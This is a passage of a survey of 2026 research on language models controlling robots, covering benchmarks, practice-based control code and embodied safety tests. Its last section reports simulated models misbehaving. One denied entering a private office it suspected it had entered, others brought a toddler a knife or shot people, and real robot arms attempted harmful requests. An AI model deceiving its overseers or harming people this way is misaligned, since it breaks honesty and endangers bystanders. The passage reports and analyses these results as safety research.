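A model can also write control code. In Larchenko and colleagues' system, Astra writes short programs that look at the scene, measure positions and set one goal at a time, such as a position and angle for the gripper. Thirty times a second, a separate controller calculates the joint movements that bring the gripper closer to the goal. It stops when the gripper arrives or gets stuck.

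A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model trained further on recordings of robots at work so that it outputs movements directly. Larchenko and colleagues built a VLA based on an open model called π0.5. It takes three camera images, the robot's joint positions and a code for the task, and predicts the next 30 movements. The robot carries out part of this sequence, and the model then predicts again from new images. The BEHAVIOR Challenge supplies 20,000 demonstrations, totaling 1,950 hours, for this kind of training. A related type of model, the world action model, also predicts what the cameras will show next. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), who placed second in the challenge, used one with 16 billion parameters in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*.

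| Approach | What the model outputs | Where the precise movement comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made skills | a skill and a target | skills that engineers built or trained earlier | the robot can't do anything outside the library |
| Control code | a program that sets goals for the hands and base | a controller that calculates joint movements | slow, and the model has to work out the geometry |
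| VLA or world action model | joint and gripper movements | human demonstrations | situations unlike the demonstrations |

Cooking bacon illustrates the weakness of trained policies. Larchenko and colleagues' 2025 policy scored 0.757 out of 1 on this task, but their 2026 policy scored zero. In seven of the ten test episodes in 2026, the tray of bacon was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 centimetres below where it was in all 199 training demonstrations. The lower shelf can't be the whole explanation, because the policy also scored zero in the other three episodes.

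### A simulated humanoid with a dish to put away

General language models have had no training on a particular robot, so having them write control code is a natural way to test them. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced such a test, AA-Robotics-Sim, in November. Each model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The robot has to walk, look around and use both hands.

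For each of the ten tasks, the model has five practice episodes in a row, each in a new scene, and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts ten scored episodes, starting each from a copy of those files. The room, lighting, layout and details of the task change every time. A full success scores 100 and partial progress scores less.

| Model | Overall score | Full successes in 100 episodes | Average score when it failed |
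|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 | 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 | 22 |

The last column, derived from the other two, shows that Astra leads almost entirely because it finished more often, since its failed attempts got about as far as Fable's.

The overall scores are a poor guide to how well the models do kitchen work. Astra got perfect scores for playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brings. Those three tasks account for 30 of its 71 points. In the dishwasher task, the robot must take one dish from a table and leave it resting in the rack. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up there in 90 episodes, so Astra failed at least half of its own attempts. In the laundry task, no model finished an episode with even one item in the washing machine.

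Pressing a piano key takes accuracy but no grip. The robot has to hold a thin dish while reaching into a machine, and a garment changes shape as soon as a hand touches it. These differences probably explain part of the result, but Astra seated the conveyor part in all ten episodes, so it can fit some objects into place. Five practice episodes may also be too few. Entrants in the BEHAVIOR Challenge could let a model practise for much longer.

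### The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge

The challenge's 100 tasks take place in seven house-sized scenes and include pouring, wiping, slicing and cooking. The average score includes partial credit. These are the leading results on the hidden test, as He and colleagues list them, with the 2025 winner for comparison.

| Entry | Method | Average score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The North Star (1st) | hierarchical, with recursive self-improvement | 0.683 | 48.2% |
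| IF1001 (2nd) | world action model | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber (3rd) | world action model | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| Anyverse (4th) | action model with a language-model coordinator | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| Autolab (5th) | the same team's action model alone | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| Robot Learning Collective (2025, 1st) | VLA | 0.260 | 12.4% |

IF1001 completed 38.1% of episodes on the public versions of the 2025 contest's 50 tasks, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner, although the time limit had fallen from twice the average human time to one and a half times. The improvement therefore isn't due to easier tasks added since that contest.

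Results that teams measured themselves need more caution. IF1001 averaged 0.613 on the public episodes, almost exactly its hidden score. Picking the best result for each task from all the team's past evaluations raised that average to 0.738, and picking the best result for each episode raised it to 0.891, with 79.5% of episodes completed. He et al. present the two higher scores as optimistic upper bounds, and the BEHAVIOR Challenge bans entries assembled this way.

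The Anyverse entry, described in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, fell from 0.641 on the public episodes to 0.498 on the hidden ones. According to the paper, a memory limit forced the team to replace its 27-billion-parameter coordinator with a two-billion-parameter one. But the action model without a coordinator also fell, from 0.604 to 0.495. For the public score, the team chose a model and settings for each task and selected records from several batches of runs, so selection probably accounts for part of the drop.

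Averages also obscure large differences between tasks. In the public episodes, the same system cooked hot dogs and made microwave popcorn in all ten attempts at each, cooked bacon in two of ten, and never met any of the goal conditions for making pizza. When it put food into storage, it met 84% of the conditions on average but completed the task in only one of ten attempts.

Hand control remains the largest obstacle for Larchenko and colleagues' vision-language-action model, which is from the team behind the 2025 winner. The team watched recordings of ten tasks from both years and labelled the causes of failure. Full success rose from 20% to 36%. Failures from doing things in the wrong order fell by about half, from 13.0 to 6.7 episodes (an episode with several causes was split among those causes). Failures to pick up or place objects accurately stayed at about 30. The team suggests that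 a policy that makes fewer early mistakes reaches the difficult grasps more often, so hand control may have improved even though the count held steady.

### What practice adds, and what it costs

For 14 of the 100 tasks, Larchenko and colleagues replaced their vision-language-action model (VLA) with Astra. Before the scored episodes, Astra practised each task in other layouts. It saved the scene just before a difficult part, such as a grasp, tried it, and read which goal conditions were met. If it kept failing, it compared its movements with human demonstrations, restored the scene and tried again. When an attempt worked, it wrote down the exact commands and measurements. In the scored episodes, it had its notes and the record of its practice, but it could no longer restore the scene or read the goal conditions.

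Astra averaged 0.639 on these tasks, against 0.108 for the VLA. The gain would be smaller on a typical task, because the team had practised 27 tasks and kept the 14 on which Astra had done better in trials or the VLA had scored about zero. He and colleagues also cite a broader test by another team, SenseNova, in which Astra attempted all 100 tasks once each and completed 37%, while the trained world action model completed 41%. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for Astra runs from 28% to 47%, so it may be slightly better or clearly worse than the trained model.

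Practice helps more on some tasks than on others. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), agents had 128 practice episodes to explore each of six tasks that most earlier entrants had failed. They averaged 46.5% of the available score, but scores on individual tasks ranged from 9% to 100%.

Astra is also slow. A typical episode took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars. As in AI2-THOR, the simulation pauses while the model computes. The challenge permits this pace because it allows one second of computing per simulator step, and there are 30 steps in a second of kitchen time, so each simulated second can take up to 30 seconds to compute.

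Combining a language model with trained policies could offer some of the advantages of both. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) used the language model Kimi K3 to direct policies trained on the challenge's data. On five tasks, with the same starting states for each method, this system completed 37 of 100 episodes, while π0.5 alone completed 7. Another system that used Kimi K3 as its planner completed 14, so how the planner is connected to the policies evidently matters a great deal.

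Larchenko and colleagues had less success with a different combination, in which Astra took over only when the VLA got stuck. Two episodes of one task scored 0.67 on average, against 0.17 for the VLA alone, but Astra never intervened in one of the two. The team concluded that it couldn't attribute any gain to the interventions and didn't submit the system.

### HomeBody: one real kitchen

In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried the skill-library approach in a real kitchen in September. Many humanoid robots use three layers: a vision-language model that plans, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns the plan into commands, and a controller that keeps the body balanced and coordinated. To find out whether a strong enough planner makes the VLA unnecessary, Huh and colleagues connected GPT-6 Astra directly to a small set of skills on a Unitree G1.

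The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen. Astra chose where to go, and the robot recorded video, depth images and laser scans. Astra then used these recordings to build a digital copy of the room in Isaac Sim. The copy and a set of saved images serve as the robot's memory of things it can't currently see, which addresses the problem RoomR poses with its walkthrough.

The researchers then gave the robot two requests. The first was to gather the coffee bags in the middle and throw away the cartons of milk and orange juice that had gone bad. The second was to fetch a person's medicine, without being told where it was, and throw out a carton on the way. Astra used its saved images to find the right drawer. The robot opened it with its right hand, handed over the medicine and discarded the carton with its left hand. The robot's skills are navigating, picking, placing, opening a drawer and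 picking from a drawer. Astra receives the result of each skill and can use it to change its next decision.

This demonstration shows that the whole chain, including search, memory and physical grasps, can work in a real room without training on that room, which a simulated benchmark can't establish. But it doesn't show how often the chain works. If a robot completes a task one time in five, researchers who film five attempts have a 67% chance of recording at least one success. *HomeBody*'s web page shows two completed tasks and gives no success rate. Its video of picking from a drawer runs at up to 14 times normal speed, while most of the others run at 1.25 times.

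The claim that the system needed no additional training is also limited, because people had already built the skills it used. A dishwasher rack, a stiff jar lid or a cupboard with a knob might each require a new skill, which the planner can't supply.

Counted trials give a better idea of reliability. The robot company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. These results come from Figure itself, but 30 homes is a far wider sample than one kitchen. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports an average success rate of 58% for real robots on 12 tabletop tasks, with 20 trials each.

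### Does good conduct in text carry over?

A robot that can fetch medicine from a drawer can also fetch a knife. Developers mostly use text to test whether a model behaves well, and the results may not apply when the model has to recognize a situation from camera images. BUTLER lost much of its ability when it moved from text to images in 2020, and a model's judgment could get worse in a similar way.

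In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in December. They wrote six everyday scenarios and presented each both as a text hypothetical and as a simulation in which the model controlled a robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but when controlling a robot they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

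These two failures seem to be of different kinds. A model that brings a toddler a knife may not have recognized the knife, the toddler or the danger, and better perception might prevent the mistake. Poor perception can also explain why a robot ends up in the wrong office, but not why the model denies having been there when it suspects it was. That denial is a failure of honesty that the text version of the test had largely missed.

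Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that they designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the counts don't reflect how often failures would happen in ordinary use. The comparison between text and simulation is more informative than either rate, because both tests used the same situations. It supports the researchers' conclusion that text-only tests can greatly overestimate how safely a model will control a robot. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and all four of its authors worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

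Models from different companies can behave very differently in the same simulation. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put five models in control of an armed delivery robot in simulation. This is far from a household task, but it also tests what a model does when something unexpected interrupts an errand. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking its way in 21 of 30 runs, and Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. Giving a model a body therefore does not always lead to harmful conduct, although zero shootings in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

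Unlike those studies, RoboHarm, which the group Robocurve published in September, tests direct requests to do harm, using real two-armed robots. The requests include stabbing a baby doll, mixing chemicals and putting a screwdriver in a toaster. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a VLA called MolmoAct2 received five such requests repeatedly. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them by one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided among models and tasks, that model refused that task every time, and the other 280 trials produced two refusals.

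The low number of refusals partly reflects the choice of models. MolmoAct2 is a VLA, which outputs movements, so it may have had no way to refuse explicitly. Stabbing a doll harms nobody, so a model that recognized the doll could reasonably go ahead, though this reasoning doesn't apply to the toaster. The most widely quoted figure comes from the headline of Downing (2026), *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. It is hard to interpret because 97% of 300 trials would leave only nine without an attempt, fewer than the number of refusals. The figure may describe a single model, or some refusals may have come after the arm had started to move.

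Popular AI argues that a model's refusals are a weak barrier and that the machine needs limits of its own. Larchenko and colleagues put such a limit on the speed of their robot's base, and it applies whatever program the model writes. Limits on force or on which tools the robot can reach could also prevent some of RoboHarm's hazards. They would do less to stop a robot from carrying a knife to a toddler, since a kitchen robot has to be able to carry knives, and whether it should bring one to someone depends on recognizing who that person is.
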